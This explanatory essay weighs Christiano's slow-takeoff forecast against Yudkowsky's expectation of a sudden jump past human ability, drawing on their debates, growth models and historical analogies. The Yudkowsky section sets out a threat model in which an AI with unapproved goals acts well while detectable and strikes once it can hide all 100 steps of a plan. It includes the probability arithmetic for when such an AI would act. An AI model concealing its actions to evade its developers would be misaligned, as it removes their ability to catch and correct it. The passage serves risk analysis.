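# Is a smooth AI takeoff likely? Christiano's slow takeoff model and the case for a jump past human ability

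## What "takeoff" means and how the dispute arose

In writing about artificial intelligence, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, together with the economic and social change that follows. It starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do about any cognitive task a human can, and ends with superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. Neither threshold is sharp, and a forecaster who sets a low bar for AGI gets a longer takeoff because the period starts earlier. Takeoff differs from *timelines*, the usual word for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Someone can expect either a smooth takeoff or a jump, whether they think AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2060.

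The main dispute is over whether AI somewhat weaker than AGI will already have changed the world by the time AGI arrives. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Paul Christiano, an American researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), expects these weaker systems to have transformed the world radically by then. He takes his opponents to believe that something makes weak AI far less useful than he supposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began writing about the dangers of superintelligence well before most of the field existed, thinks the world could look fairly ordinary until shortly before AGI arrives. Both expect AI to end up far beyond human ability.

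Much of the recent evidence comes from large language models (LLMs), such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. An LLM is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values, that learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. LLMs have improved partly because developers use more computation on them and partly because of *algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in methods that yield the same performance from less computation, or better performance from the same amount. Forecasters often multiply the two to get *effective compute*. For example, ten times the computation, used by methods ten times as efficient, counts as a hundredfold increase.

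### Speed and continuity

Speed is a matter of how long takeoff lasts. Continuity is a matter of whether someone who had plotted the earlier trend could have roughly extrapolated each step. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French centre for AI safety, describes continuity as a measure of surprise. People run the two together because the best-known fast scenario is also a sudden one, but all four combinations are possible:

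- Slow and continuous: AI improves by about the same percentage every year for two decades, each model somewhat ahead of the last, much as GPT-4 followed GPT-3.
- Fast and continuous: AI systems take over AI research, and their ability doubles in a year, then in a month, then in a week. A forecaster with the right curve could have seen it coming, and would still have had very little time.
- Slow and discontinuous: a new training method delivers in one step what the old trend would have taken ten years to deliver. Then not much happens for several years, until somebody finds another.
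- Fast and discontinuous: a system that could handle only narrow tasks acquires general reasoning after one change of method and passes the best humans within days.

Readers most often overlook the second combination, a takeoff that is continuous but fast. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but which nobody should ski down. He was discussing a model that the researcher Tom Davidson built for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. He estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. The model isn't evidence that takeoff will be continuous, because it assumes from the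 start that ability rises continuously with training computation and better algorithms, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains. But it does show that a takeoff could take only a few years even if there are no jumps.

The phrase "slow takeoff" is unfortunate, because the change it describes would still be fast. Christiano defines it as world output doubling over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. At present a doubling takes roughly 25 years. CeSIA reports that he compares it to an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) wrote that the whole process would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to cope with it unless they had prepared. If weak AI is as useful as he thinks, AI would also change the world sooner than on the fast view, in which little happens until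 AGI. Raemon, who helps run the forum LessWrong, complained about the term in a 2024 post titled "'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'", which appears on the forum's *AI Takeoff* page.

### Inputs, ability and effect

A claim that takeoff will be smooth is incomplete unless we know which curve is supposed to be smooth. There are at least three, and any of them can jump while the others do not.

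The first is the curve of inputs: money, computation and ideas. Suppose that governments ban large training runs for five years while factories keep making chips. When the ban ends, the computation used in the largest run jumps because a stock of unused hardware, called an *overhang*, has built up. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* gives this as a reason to be wary of a moratorium, though chip makers may well produce less if data centres stop buying, which would make the jump smaller.

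The second curve is capability, or what the systems can do. It can jump even while inputs grow steadily, if only one idea was missing. Chess programs improved smoothly for decades, while Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) describes AlphaGo, the Go program DeepMind unveiled in 2016, as a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs.

AI's effect on the world can jump even when its ability grows steadily. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year from a very low start, while researchers can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely, although the growth rate is the same. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism* takes a real example from research on technological trends. The first aeroplane that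 could cross the Atlantic without stopping was far faster than any ship, so the record time for the crossing fell abruptly, even though aircraft had been gaining range for years. Effects can also lag behind ability. Regulators may keep a capable system off the roads for years, so that its ability climbs with no change in the economic statistics.

Yudkowsky could therefore accept that AI capability will rise perfectly smoothly and still deny that takeoff will be slow in Christiano's sense, because Christiano defines slow takeoff by the growth of world output. Almost any invention looks gradual on some graph chosen in hindsight. Smooth progress helps people prepare only if it shows up in a measure they were already watching.

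### From 2008 to 2025

The argument began in late 2008 with a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, a researcher at what later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), debated whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, which they called "foom". Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades. Yudkowsky expected the passage to superintelligence to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

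*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from the dispute, and the opening exchange already contains much of the later argument. Hanson imagined a company named UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to enter the wider market only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer, who proposed a set of mutually improving computer tools in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right idea years before nearly everyone else and a skilled team to carry it out, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced any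 competitors.

Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead attributed a competitor's success to how fast its output becomes an input to its own next round of improvement. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Yudkowsky did accept Hanson's list of factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest. One of these was "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Much of the later dispute is about whether intelligence is lumpy in that sense.

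The two men debated again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote up his side as a technical report in 2013. Hanson's position meanwhile lost some influence because he had expected the first human-level AI to consist of uploaded human brains, and machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading did. This had little to do with gradualism.

Christiano took over the gradualist side with an essay he posted on his blog, *The Sideways View*, on 24 February 2018. He argued that a continuous acceleration spread across a large firm or the broader economy was more likely than a breakthrough within a small group. He accepts that AI will improve AI and that runaway growth will follow, but he argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. He told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

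On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage in an online chat, and then argued with Christiano directly. Other alignment researchers, including Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah, joined the conversations that autumn, and MIRI began publishing the transcripts in November. *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*, a summary from the following year, found that the participants often talked past one another and struggled to name predictions on which they would disagree. Alexander also complained that both sides kept trading analogies. Christiano cited computers, chess programs and the Industrial Revolution, while Yudkowsky cited nuclear bombs, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers. With so many analogies to choose from, a debater can support whatever conclusion he wants, so the transcripts are a better guide to what each man believes than to who is right.

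By 2025, the view that takeoff would be sudden had become unpopular even among people who work on AI risk. Steven Byrnes, an AGI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, defended it that June in *Foom & Doom 1*. His impression, not based on a survey, was that probably more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance saw LLMs as being on a smooth path to superintelligence. Byrnes instead expects superintelligence to come from a still undiscovered kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's. Like Yudkowsky, he expects a sharp takeoff, but he does not think it requires AI to improve itself.

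### What depends on the answer

The dispute matters because the speed of takeoff affects how much people will see before AI systems are too powerful to correct. In a fast takeoff, as Alexander describes it, the conventional view may still be that transformative AI is thirty years away when the first such system appears. Researchers would need to have the theory of alignment ready by then, without having tried it on anything comparable. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is under way, and there is time to study AI slightly below human level and involve governments. It then makes sense to put more effort into institutions and less into getting every technical detail right in advance.

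Testing depends on continuity at least as much as on speed. Developers today find a flaw in one model, such as a trick that gets it to ignore its rules, and fix it in the next. Many also hope to use each generation of models to help align the next. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out that this could work even in a fairly fast takeoff, as long as the new model is not too far ahead of the old one. A large jump breaks the method however many years have passed, because developers can then learn little about the new model from the older one.

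Takeoff speed matters to governments mostly because it affects how much time they have to respond. Regulation tends to follow events, and officials need months or years to draft a rule and bring it into force, so a year between the first very powerful systems and AGI may be worth several years now. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used similar reasoning to defend moving quickly. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was for AGI to come soon and takeoff to be slow, partly because an early start leaves less of an overhang in computation. One reader of the *Short timelines* post objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its pace depends mostly on the technology. That seems broadly right. A company can decide to bring AGI closer, but whether takeoff is then slow depends on whether AI improves smoothly or jumps past human ability, which is the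 question in dispute.

A slow takeoff would bring its own dangers. Many competing firms and states would hold power, and none of them could control the overall course. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* adds that a sharp threshold, such as the first test of a nuclear bomb, at least gives people an occasion to stop and check the danger, whereas researchers who advance in many small steps may never examine any one of them carefully.

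On Byrnes's view, the usual plans for governance would work poorly. If the new algorithm needs as little computation as he expects, tens of thousands of parties could train a superintelligence, and knowing the location of every giant data centre would help a government only a little. He also expects no period when the dangerous kind of system is in ordinary use but still weak enough to study, so he wants technical safety work to start long before it arrives.

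## Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Christiano expects exactly the period that Byrnes rules out, in which AI is already changing the world but is still weak enough to study. He starts from an ordinary fact about technology: people usually manage a slightly worse version of something before they manage the thing itself. In outline, the argument that Christiano published in 2018 runs as follows:

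1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would itself transform the world. It would make the economy grow almost as fast as the better system would, and give its owners almost as much military power.
3. So growth accelerates, and the world changes radically, before the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

Christiano expects the slightly worse AI to come first because designers can make trade-offs. A team that cannot yet build a system that is general, fast and cheap may still be able to build one that is general but slow, or fast but expensive. Many teams look for the most useful combination available, and each improvement gives them slightly more options. If so, no team suddenly produces a system that is far better than every existing one in every respect.

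"Slightly worse" could mean that the earlier system contains nearly the same ideas or that it can do nearly the same things. This ambiguity recurs throughout *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have anything like 95% of the ability. Christiano replied that he had no strong view about how much technology the earlier systems would share, but claimed that they could do practically the same thing. He argued that if the system that ends the world can improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was one that could have done it in a month, so the explosive improvement would have started with that earlier system.

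On this reading, it is fairly easy to believe that the slightly worse AI would transform the economy, since it can do nearly everything the better one can. The claim that it must arrive years before the better one is harder to believe, and Christiano supports it with an argument about investors and another about how new technologies overtake old ones.

### The four-year criterion

Christiano wanted a definition that people could check against economic statistics. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. He also requires an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. He uses output because he thinks it is a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military ones.

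On the fast view as he describes it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. He expects AI that is merely very powerful to bring growth of perhaps 50% a year, and a stronger system to bring 100% some years later. If output doubles in *n* years at a steady rate, it grows by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 each year, which gives these figures:

| Years for output to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|
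| 23 | about 3% |
| 8 | about 9% |
| 4 | about 19% |
| 2 | about 41% |
| 1 | 100% |

An economy that grows 50% a year doubles in about 20 months. At 3,000% a year it doubles in about ten weeks.

The word "complete" means that the four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Without this requirement, almost every takeoff would count as slow, because any economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over a four-year interval containing that year, provided it did not shrink in the other three.

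Even so, the four-year condition is weaker than it looks. An economy that grew by 3% for three years, 84% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth would satisfy it, but few people would call that gradual. The eight-year condition excludes this case because eight years of growth at 3% add only about 27%, so no eight-year doubling would have come before the first two-year one.

World output is also an imperfect measure of what AI has done. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI makes cheaper and half on goods whose prices do not change. If the first group becomes ten times cheaper, the whole basket costs 45% less. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket costs almost 50% less. Statisticians could therefore miss most of the change.

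Yudkowsky accepts that the criterion separates his view from Christiano's, but he thinks the description of the fast view does not match his own. He does not expect a year of 3,000% growth. In his main scenario, the economy keeps growing at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. If an AI's conversion of the solar system into something else counts as the first one-year doubling, he is willing to predict that no four-year doubling will come before it.

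Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's remark that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger effect on the world sooner. The remark is true if we count back from the arrival of superintelligence. But Yudkowsky said that if we count forward from today, slow-takeoff views usually imply that the large effects come later. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the date of superintelligence is in dispute, so Christiano's description isn't neutral.

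### Hyperbolic growth

A slow takeoff may still leave little time. Suppose that each doubling of world output takes half as long as the one before. After a four-year doubling come doublings of two years, one year, six months and so on, and all of them together take eight years:

4 + 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 8

Half of those eight years have gone by the time the four-year doubling is complete. The one-year doubling begins only two years after that.

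Economists call growth of this kind hyperbolic. In exponential growth, the economy grows by the same percentage each year however large it gets, so every doubling takes equally long. In hyperbolic growth the percentage rises as the economy gets larger. A simple formula covers both:

d*Y*/d*t* = *a* *Y*^(1+*B*)

Here *Y* is output, *t* is time, *a* is a positive constant, and *B* measures how strongly the size of the economy speeds up its growth. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is greater than zero, the solution is

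*Y*(*t*) = [*aB*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*B*)

where *T* is a date, known as the singularity, at which the formula gives infinite output. Each doubling takes 2^(−*B*) times as long as the last, which is half as long when *B* is 1. Actual output cannot become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point before *T*. Its use is to show how quickly the later doublings follow once the earlier ones have begun.

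How much warning people get depends on *B*. One commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* estimated it at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. With that value, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, and the whole process lasts between twelve and thirteen years from the start of the four-year doubling. The one-year doubling begins about five and a half years after the four-year doubling ends, which is nearly three times as much warning as people would get if each doubling took exactly half as long as the one before.

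Christiano says the history of economic output strongly influences his view of the future. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years, and the next three took about 600, 200 and 100. The four after that took 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. Growth then slowed. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after it had already lasted longer than that when he wrote. This roughly matches Open Philanthropy's figures, in which world output was $74 trillion in 2019, twice its level in 2000.

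The acceleration in economic growth stopped about half a century ago. Scott Alexander discusses this history in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* also raises doubts about the earlier record. It finds that a model of hyperbolic growth may no longer predict a singularity if researchers use more recent data to estimate a key parameter, and that the model probably overstates how much innovation drove growth before modern times. Past growth shows that the world economy can speed up a great deal, but it gives little reason to expect another acceleration unless something such as AI causes one. Christiano has to argue separately that AI would do so.

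### Two earlier accelerations

Christiano chose the four-year threshold so that a fast takeoff, with the world economy doubling in one year without first doubling over four, would be more abrupt than any plausible historical precedent. If there were no precedent, a forecaster could reasonably start out sceptical of a fast takeoff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, checked this against a historical series of world output. He looked for every time output doubled without having first doubled over a period at most four times as long. He found two cases. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4,000 to 3,000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4,000 BC, roughly when agriculture began, although the series shows no earlier doubling in 24,000 years or less. The records for that period are sparse.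 At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken around 45,000 years.

When a participant in the online discussion of the 2021 transcripts pointed this out, Christiano conceded that he had been wrong. He remained somewhat sceptical of the figures and suspected that later revisions would make both accelerations less sharp, but he agreed that a fourfold change in doubling time would still not look so strange. He amended his description of the threshold, comparing a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up about 10,000 times.

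Neither doubling is strong evidence about AI. Nobody measured output in 4,000 BC, and the early part of the series seems to consist largely of population estimates multiplied by a roughly constant income per person. The concession still matters because Christiano can no longer say that a fast takeoff would be without precedent, so his case depends more on his arguments about technology and investment.

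### The investment argument

Suppose that a company can raise $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile to raise $5 billion and train a weaker AI that could transform the world. Someone would probably have done so, because it would have brought six months of enormous profits, and the world would already look very different when the $10 billion system arrived. He makes the same point about military power. If an AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller but still large advantage, and used it to take what the owner has.

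For this to work, half the money has to buy a system that is already extremely useful. Investors have to know which kind of system to pay for, and governments have to let the owner sell what it produces. Yudkowsky grants that people could profit from more primitive versions if technology, ability and effects on the world all rise smoothly together, but he thinks Christiano has assumed that they do. He thinks it quite possible that someone will spend $1 billion on the research that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, because most of the money will have gone to a related line of research. He also allows that an earlier system, such as a superhuman translator, might earn a good deal for six months, which would satisfy its investors without doubling world output.

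The argument also covers only six months, while the criterion covers four years. Extending it to four years means repeating the step eight times and halving the sum each time. A $10 billion system then implies a profitable $625 million system two years earlier and a $39 million system four years earlier. It is much less obvious that such cheap systems would change the economy enough for output to double over those four years. The argument is stronger if spending rises slowly, since the earlier systems then cost nearly as much as the final one.

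Christiano seems to accept that the pace of spending matters. He told Yudkowsky that he expected trillions of dollars of investment before the end, which would make it hard for anyone to get far ahead. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if the world had spent only $100 billion on research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

### How a new technology overtakes an old one

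Many people who expect a jump imagine that someone will discover a method much better than the current one. Christiano agrees that new methods often replace old ones, but he argues that this doesn't usually produce a jump, because the new method tends to start out worse. Early cars, solar panels and digital computers all needed years of work before they could compete with what people already used. In a large field, he argues, people notice that the new method is improving faster and invest heavily in it well before it overtakes the old one. A forecaster can then plot the progress of both and estimate when the curves will cross.

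Suppose, for example, that the old technology produces 100 units a year and grows by 3%, while the new one produces 1 unit and doubles every year. Total output grows by 4% in the first year, 10% in the fourth and 37% in the seventh. The new technology overtakes the old near the end of that seventh year, and anyone plotting both curves would have years of notice. But if the new technology doubled every week, it would overtake the old one in under seven weeks, and both curves would be just as continuous. So Christiano also needs to show that the new technology will be doubling slowly when it overtakes the old.

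Christiano thinks that when AI's output matches that of humans, AI will take about a year to become twice as useful. Unless research spending is rising much faster by then, progress should resemble progress shortly before. The same reasoning applies to AI that does AI research. If AI overtakes human researchers as soon as it improves things as fast as they do, a doubling will still take about a year when that happens. Christiano asked why anyone would expect AI to stay behind until its ability doubles every ten seconds. He compared this to human culture, which he would expect to overtake biological evolution when the two were equally fast. Yudkowsky asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been just as fast as evolution. He also doubted that anyone could put "real actual AI progress" on a graph.

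Some readers of the transcripts thought cars were a better example for Yudkowsky. Crude cars existed for a long time with little attention before cars displaced horses, and an investor with all his money in horses would still have found the change abrupt. Neglect can even make the change faster, since a neglected technology has more room to improve once money moves to it. Christiano replied that cars had replaced horses slowly, with many poor cars on the way, though he admitted he did not know the history well.

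Christiano allows for exceptions. If a technology has a fixed cost equal to a large share of world output, and no smaller version of it works, the first working version may be far better than what came before. A company can also work in private for years, so that its steady progress looks like a jump to outsiders. But he finds it implausible that more than 30% of technological progress comes from methods that appear from nowhere and leap over the competition. One critic answered that such leaps could be rare and still account for most of what matters, because a few technologies have far more impact than all the others. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude about AGI from the usual pattern of progress.

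### Key insights, universality, understanding and deployment

Much of Christiano's essay briefly answers arguments for expecting a jump. One is that AGI may be out of reach until someone finds a key insight, and then come quickly. Christiano replies that this pattern has been uncommon in the history of technology, and that past applications of AI, which he considers the closest analogies, have depended relatively little on such insights. He sets aside the gap between chimpanzees and humans because evolution was not trying to make either of them useful. Yudkowsky answered with a list of cases in which he thinks a few ideas made a sudden difference, including fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo and the transformer, the network design behind modern LLMs.

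Christiano also doubts that AI's ability will shoot up if it has to cross a threshold to become universal. A universal system, in his sense, could learn on its own and reach any level of ability given enough time. He thinks designers will want universality so much that they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so the first universal systems will be weak. He even suspects that researchers could already build one but don't bother because it would be very slow. Yudkowsky finds it plausible that generality will first appear in a weak system. He replies that its builders could then give it a hundred times as much computation, and that nothing guarantees they would need five years to reach a dangerous level of ability.

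Some people also expect understanding to "click". Since facts about the world are connected, they think a system might go from understanding very little to understanding nearly everything. Christiano writes that he does not yet understand this argument and is unsure whether there is anything in it. Yudkowsky said that this was not quite the idea. Natural selection shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, and the same brains later proved able to build spaceships. He expects a similar jump in how widely an AI's skills carry over to tasks it never trained on.

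One objection to a slow takeoff is that companies take years to adopt a new technology, so AGI may arrive before they have put its weaker predecessors to use. Christiano answers that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast, and AI in between will take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky responds that most of the delay comes from regulation and institutional reluctance, which moderately better AI would not remove. He points out that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, but getting permission to sell it takes far longer. Perfect machine translation would likewise leave most barriers to trade and migration in place.

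When Yudkowsky asked what AI could improve under such rules, Christiano named factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He accepted that some jurisdictions would refuse to build things but doubted that the whole world would. Deployment lag is a better objection to the four-year criterion than to smooth progress, since slow deployment could make Christiano's prediction about output fail even if he was right about the technology.

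### How sure Christiano is

Christiano holds these views less firmly than his exchanges with Yudkowsky might suggest. In the discussion of the 2021 transcripts, he put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own definition, at about 30%, and the chance of the wilder kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10–20%. When a critic called his predictions overconfident, he replied that he gave similar odds to several other strange futures, including one with no explosive growth and one in which growth accelerates rapidly although AI has automated only a moderate share of mental work.

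Christiano does think a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or cannot do so for reasons unrelated to its ability, and then one day become willing. His forecast therefore assumes that people will use AI in research roughly as soon as it helps.

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a sign that would favour one of their views before any catastrophe. Christiano suggested a year in which world output grows by 10%, which he thought very likely to happen first. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic. He said that such growth was compatible with his view, but that if AI had clearly caused it, it would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true. They found no equally clear sign for Yudkowsky's view, because it places the decisive event shortly before the end of the world. Yudkowsky also suggested a bet on whether income from Codex,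 OpenAI's programming model, would grow smoothly or in jumps, but they did not settle on terms.

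## Yudkowsky's case that smoothness is not the default

Yudkowsky agrees that a slightly worse AI will probably come before the first incredibly intelligent one, but he doubts that this tells us much. He says that after almost any invention, someone can find an earlier device that resembled it and conclude that the world had plenty of warning, even if the resemblance has nothing to do with what made the invention important. Christiano's argument requires an earlier system that had nearly the same effect on the world, and a device that nearly worked may have had no effect.

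### Nearly the same design, much less effect

Yudkowsky's central objection is that a precursor can have 95% of a later system's design and less than 10% of its effect. He thinks much of Christiano's essay depends on the opposite intuition, and he said he had trouble thinking of a clear case where it held. The percentages are loose, since there is no agreed way to count the parts of a design, but the logic doesn't depend on them. A machine with nineteen of its twenty parts is 95% as useful if each part adds a twentieth of the usefulness, but useless if it needs all twenty to work. Christiano's argument requires AI to be more like the machine whose parts each add a share.

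One of Yudkowsky's examples is Bitcoin. He points out that there was no cryptocurrency a year earlier that used all but one of the ideas of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, and handled a tenth as many transactions. Several people had proposed similar systems in the 1990s, but none came into general use. A company called e-gold, which let customers pay each other in gold that it held for them, did attract users, but American prosecutors brought charges against it. No company runs Bitcoin, so prosecutors couldn't stop it the same way. Yudkowsky is right that this difference in design mattered a great deal, but its effect took years to appear, so Bitcoin is a good example of a jump in design but a poor one of a jump in effect. Bitcoin began in 2009, somebody paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas in 2010, and only in 2021 were all the bitcoins in existence worth a trillion dollars.

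He also asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's market value. This example is weaker, because Amazon's market value is little evidence of how suddenly online shopping arrived. Book Stacks Unlimited, a shop in Ohio, was selling books online before Amazon opened in 1995, and its customers got much the same service. Amazon became worth so much more partly because a large online shop has lower costs and attracts more sellers, so a small lead grows. Online sales took about two decades to go from under 1% of American retail to more than a tenth. Later in the same response, Yudkowsky partly concedes the point when he allows that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their most important technology, since Christiano's claim was about the industry. The example is better evidence for a separate worry, that one company could end up with most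 of the power even if progress is perfectly smooth.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Wright brothers, who did not first build aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. They did build gliders, and made hundreds of flights in them in 1902. Powered flight still had a threshold, because an aeroplane with slightly too little lift or thrust stays on the ground. But the longest flight on the first day, in December 1903, lasted only 59 seconds. When Yudkowsky brought up the Wright Flyer again in the conversation, he said he was thinking of a machine that improves itself and so bypasses the world economy. Christiano replied that the aeroplane had to get much better before it was important, and that aviation became more like an industry as it did. He thinks few people had worked on flight because the first aeroplanes would be worth so little. The Flyer couldn't improve itself, so although it was a sudden invention,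 it didn't have the kind of sudden effect Yudkowsky expects from AI.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, may support Yudkowsky's case better than any of the three. The first version surprised specialists in 2018, and even after that, the second did far better in 2020 than they expected. Yudkowsky points out that only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. This was a large gain in ability in a field that people were already watching. Christiano didn't know what AlphaFold 2 was good for and guessed that its economic value was fairly small. He would be surprised by research that produced something worth far more than it cost, but not by a tenfold return if somebody had picked the example because it worked so well.

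Christiano considers nuclear weapons the closest historical match for what Yudkowsky expects, and puts them at the outer limit of what is plausible for AI. Yudkowsky remarked that anyone can make even the bomb look like business as usual by choosing a measure such as destruction per dollar across the whole industry. Christiano then used such a measure. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, and he thought the bomb would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to significantly improve destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky's remark is a good answer to this, because people in a city under attack care about how much destruction one bomb can cause, and that jumped enormously.

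Yudkowsky complained that whenever he describes one way for smooth technical progress to end in a sudden catastrophe, people assume his whole view depends on that story. He only needs the story to be possible, because Christiano infers a large earlier effect from the existence of a similar earlier system. A counterexample shows that this inference can fail but not how often it does, and Christiano claims only that smooth progress is likely.

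### From technology to effect

Christiano's forecast requires steady improvement in the technology to produce steady improvement in the AI's thinking, and that improvement to produce a steady increase in the AI's effect on the world. Yudkowsky says that smooth relationships between causes and effects exist, but that they aren't usually of this kind.

Yudkowsky's main illustration is an AI that wants something its developers would not approve of. If it can hide only 95% of what it does, it expects them to catch it, so it behaves well. A slightly better AI that can hide everything, and knows it can, pursues what it wants. A small improvement in ability has completely changed the behaviour. He adds that there is a further gap between an AI that is moderately sure it can hide everything and one that is very sure.

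Suppose a plan takes 100 actions, and the developers will stop it if they notice even one. If the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each action, independently of the others, it completes the plan about 0.6% of the time. At 99% per action it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. An AI with a lot to lose would wait until its chance of success was around 90%. Anyone measuring how well it hides each action would see a gradual rise of a few percentage points, while the damage it did would jump from none to all that the plan could cause.

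The story assumes that the AI judges its own skill accurately and that every AI like it is equally patient. An AI that overestimated its skill or was less patient would act too early, and its developers would have the kind of warning Christiano expects. Yudkowsky considered this and thinks the developers would most likely notice an AI avoiding things they dislike and be pleased. If they were alarmed instead, he expects they would stop, try to fix the problem, fail, and watch somebody else go ahead. His second answer is about the difficulty of alignment and the behaviour of competitors, so it could be true however smooth takeoff is.

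An AI's owners can also create thresholds. Yudkowsky imagines a team whose system can design tiny factories, but not ones good enough to stop anyone else from ending the world. Demonstrating the system would attract unwelcome attention and gain the team little, so the team would keep it secret until they had something better, and nobody outside would learn that the weaker version existed.

Other thresholds are commercial. Yudkowsky said that a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is almost worthless, and he thought GPT-3 had few applications because it too was not quite right and not quite complete. Christiano thought GPT-3's stupidity was a much bigger problem than the cases it failed to cover. The disagreement is important because each smarter model should be worth somewhat more than the last if stupidity is what limits usefulness, but most of the value arrives with the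 last few percent if the limit is incompleteness.

### Why output may stay on trend until the end

Yudkowsky considers world output one of the smoothest measures he knows, and he uses that smoothness to argue against Christiano. Output sums an enormous number of things, most of which depend on several stages of production, so the other stages limit the gain from a great improvement in one. He therefore expects output to stay near its trend until an AI can bypass the human economy and build its own. If he is right, output is a poor way to detect the approach of a single very powerful technology.

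Yudkowsky thinks regulation adds to this, because in the modern economy small amounts of cleverness are blocked and only amounts large enough to get round the authorities are rewarded. Someone who improved on e-gold by 10% would have found that e-gold was already illegal. He says the costs of aircraft and medical devices are mainly regulatory too. Governments that wanted to double output could open their borders and let people build houses. They do neither, so he expects them to stop AIs from building houses as well. He doesn't think alarm would change this. When he wrote, in September 2021, rich countries had obtained most of their own Covid vaccines, and as far as he could see nobody was scrambling to build more factories.

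Yudkowsky blames much of this on institutions, and self-driving cars are his example. A car that can handle 99% of situations would work perfectly well in a new, fenced city that allowed only self-driving cars. He said that a more sensible civilisation would have started building such cities years earlier. He found it plausible that world output in that civilisation would double before AGI had much effect, though perhaps not within four years. He thinks our civilisation will leave the technology unused.

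Research prototypes also tend to be well ahead of products on sale. Yudkowsky suggested that the company that ends the world will be able to use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, which regulators would normally have approved a few years later.

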